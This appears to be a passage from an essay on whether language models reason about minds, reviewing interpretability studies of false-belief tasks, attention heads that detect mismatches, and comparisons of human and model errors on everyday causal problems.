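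Nikhil Prakash and colleagues described part of the process in 2025. As Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) explain in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, the model makes two copies of an identifier. It stores one with a piece of information from the story and places the other at the later token where it will need that information. Attention heads then match the two copies and retrieve the stored information. Prakash and colleagues called this a lookback. Another signal, which depends on whether one character can see what another does, controls whether a change becomes part of the first character's belief.

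Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model keeps a belief apart from the truth. They used prompts in which, for example, Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They found a small set of directions in the hidden states that controlled the model's answer about Anna's belief. Across three models, these directions had 87–95% as much effect on the answer about the real colour. The models seem to store the colour in the same form whether someone believes it or it is true.

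The choice between belief and truth happens later, at the end of the question. Given the prompt "The cup is", the model normally answers "red". The researchers took part of the hidden state from a prompt about someone who believed a different object was a different colour, and inserted it at this point. The model then answered "blue" every time and never gave the colour from the other prompt, so the inserted part contained an instruction to report the belief, but not the belief itself. When the researchers removed the corresponding part from OLMo 2 as it answered questions about beliefs, its accuracy fell from 96% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

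In one of the models, a probe on the hidden state at the colour word classified the colour as a belief or a fact with perfect accuracy. But the directions that controlled the answer at that word did not distinguish between the two, so the probe result alone would have been misleading.

Many of these prompts stated the belief, which makes the task easier than the one in David's story. Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs that the model had to infer. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer about her belief changed in 99% of cases. So the model worked out what Carol believed from what she had seen, at least in stories as simple as this.

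### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

Sahin and colleagues asked whether models solve false-belief tasks with a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds, and compared three kinds of problem. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane, and the model must say where Alice will go to find it. In the second, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model must say where the photograph shows it. The third uses Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate copy of list `a` and doesn't change when `a` does. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too. Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied list all preserve an earlier state of something that has since changed.

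The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers. They ran it on two versions of a problem, moved one head's output from the first run to the second, and measured the change in

score of the answer they predicted − score of the original correct answer

where the scores are those that the model turns into probabilities.

To find heads that detect a mismatch, they chose pairs of stories with the same correct answer. For example, in one story Alice misses the truck's move from Elm to Juniper, so she will go to Elm. In the other, she sees it move from Juniper to Elm, so she will also go to Elm. If a head signals that Alice's belief is out of date, copying its output from the first story into the second should make the model answer "Juniper", as if she had missed the move in the second story. That answer is wrong in both stories, so the head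 can't produce it just by passing on the correct answer from the first.

The heads with the largest effects of this kind were in layers 29 to 35. Another group, in layers 36 to 46, mostly retrieved the answer. When both the mismatch and the answer differed between stories, the sum of each head's two separate effects predicted its combined effect with a correlation of 0.98. The same pattern appeared in a larger model, Gemma 2.

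Mostly the same heads detected mismatches in all three kinds of problem. The heads' effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, and at 0.87 between beliefs and code. The signals were also partly interchangeable. When the researchers steered the mismatch heads in belief stories, a direction taken from photographs worked slightly better than one taken from beliefs, and a direction taken from code had 75% of the belief direction's effect. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker, with the belief direction having only 36% of the effect of code's own direction.

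The researchers also tested whether the mismatch signal directs the later heads' attention. Just before those heads, they added or subtracted the average difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief stories. The heads' attention switched from the correct location to the other one, but the model changed its answer to the other location in only 31% of the true-belief stories and 5% of the false-belief ones. The heads' attention must therefore be only part of what determines the answer.

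### Whether a general mechanism counts against reasoning about minds

In people, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs with the same content. Many neuroscientists have concluded from this that people have dedicated machinery for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such machinery in their models. A sceptic could argue that a model which handles Alice's false belief the same way it handles an out-of-date photograph isn't reasoning about her mind.

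If a model can solve the false-belief task with a mechanism that also handles photographs and lists, then passing doesn't show that the model represents Alice as someone who thinks. The shared mechanism is weaker evidence against the claim that the model has worked out what she believes, because anyone predicting where Alice will go has to compare what she last saw with what has happened since. Similarly, people use the same arithmetic to work out the age of a friend and the age of a building, and they still know how old their friend is.

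The experiment could also have missed processes that are specific to beliefs. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs only at the last token of the prompt. By then the model had read the whole story and could already have worked out that driving away keeps Alice from learning about the move. That inference is about what a person can see, whereas the photograph and the list require knowing about cameras and Python. In one of the belief stories, Jennifer learns from a phone call, which could never update a photograph, that her friend has dyed her hair. Qwen was right 93% of the time across all the stories in which the character's belief was up to date. Several different inferences may all lead to the same mismatch signal. Sahin and colleagues accept that they may have missed circuits specific to beliefs.

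The study is stronger evidence against the idea that memorised stories are the whole explanation. Memorising a stock plot about someone who leaves the room wouldn't explain why the model uses much the same attention heads for Python lists. The model could still be using a template, but it would have to be as abstract as "an earlier record of something that has since changed".

Sahin and colleagues did not test whether the same heads help models infer desires or intentions, so the results don't show how a model might represent what Alice wants. There is no obvious equivalent of the photograph test for desires, because a photograph can be out of date but has no goals. If the heads detect only mismatches, they could help Marta's assistant infer that David is wrong about the garage, but not that he is asking for the wine because the guests have arrived.

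### People make similar mistakes

Ullman and others took failures on altered stories as a sign that the models had used shortcuts. This inference holds only if a system that really understands a situation wouldn't change its answer because of an irrelevant detail. Studdiford and Lupyan used 433 problems about everyday causes and effects to test whether people meet that standard.

People were right only 71% of the time, and small changes to a problem had large effects. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people judged correctly that the coffee was more likely to get colder than warmer. When stew was on the table instead, fewer than 1% judged correctly. A second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when shown the same problems again, and some wrote justifications for them, so the mistakes were not just lapses of attention. The same kinds of problem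 were also difficult for models. Across types of problem, the results of Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model, correlated with people's at 0.89.

To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan compared two kinds of change to each problem. Changing "north" to "south" alters the answer, while changing a painting to a mountain shouldn't. They identified the attention heads, which they also call neurons, that responded more to one kind of change than the other. When they switched off the heads that responded more to irrelevant content, Gemma's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off those that responded more to the abstract relation had less effect than switching off heads at random.

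This shows which heads make the model resemble people, mistakes included, but not that people's brains work the same way. Some of the human "mistakes" may also be reasonable guesses about what someone is doing. People usually heat stew on a stove but seldom put a cup of coffee on one. A reader who learns that Ali turned on the stove may assume he is about to warm the stew, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. Grice's listener makes this kind of inference, which depends on the content that the experiment treats as irrelevant. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous.

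Brittleness alone can't prove that a system doesn't reason, unless we are willing to conclude that people don't reason either. Studdiford and Lupyan agree that people can step back and see their mistakes, but this ability isn't unique to people, because Claude did the same when asked about Jake's shoe box. A more useful test is to give people the same altered problems. Sahin and colleagues cite earlier findings that adults also fail some altered false-belief stories. If people pass an altered problem that models fail, this suggests that the two rely on different things. The comparison between people and models on misleading instructions used this approach, and it supported only part of the original criticism.

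Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90% and 87% of the everyday problems right, compared with 71% for people, but their answers were less like people's because they avoided many common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan think it more likely that these models still rely on pattern matching, and that better training has taught them to choose abstractions that suit the task. They may instead use more abstract models of the world, but the researchers could not look inside the strongest models to check.
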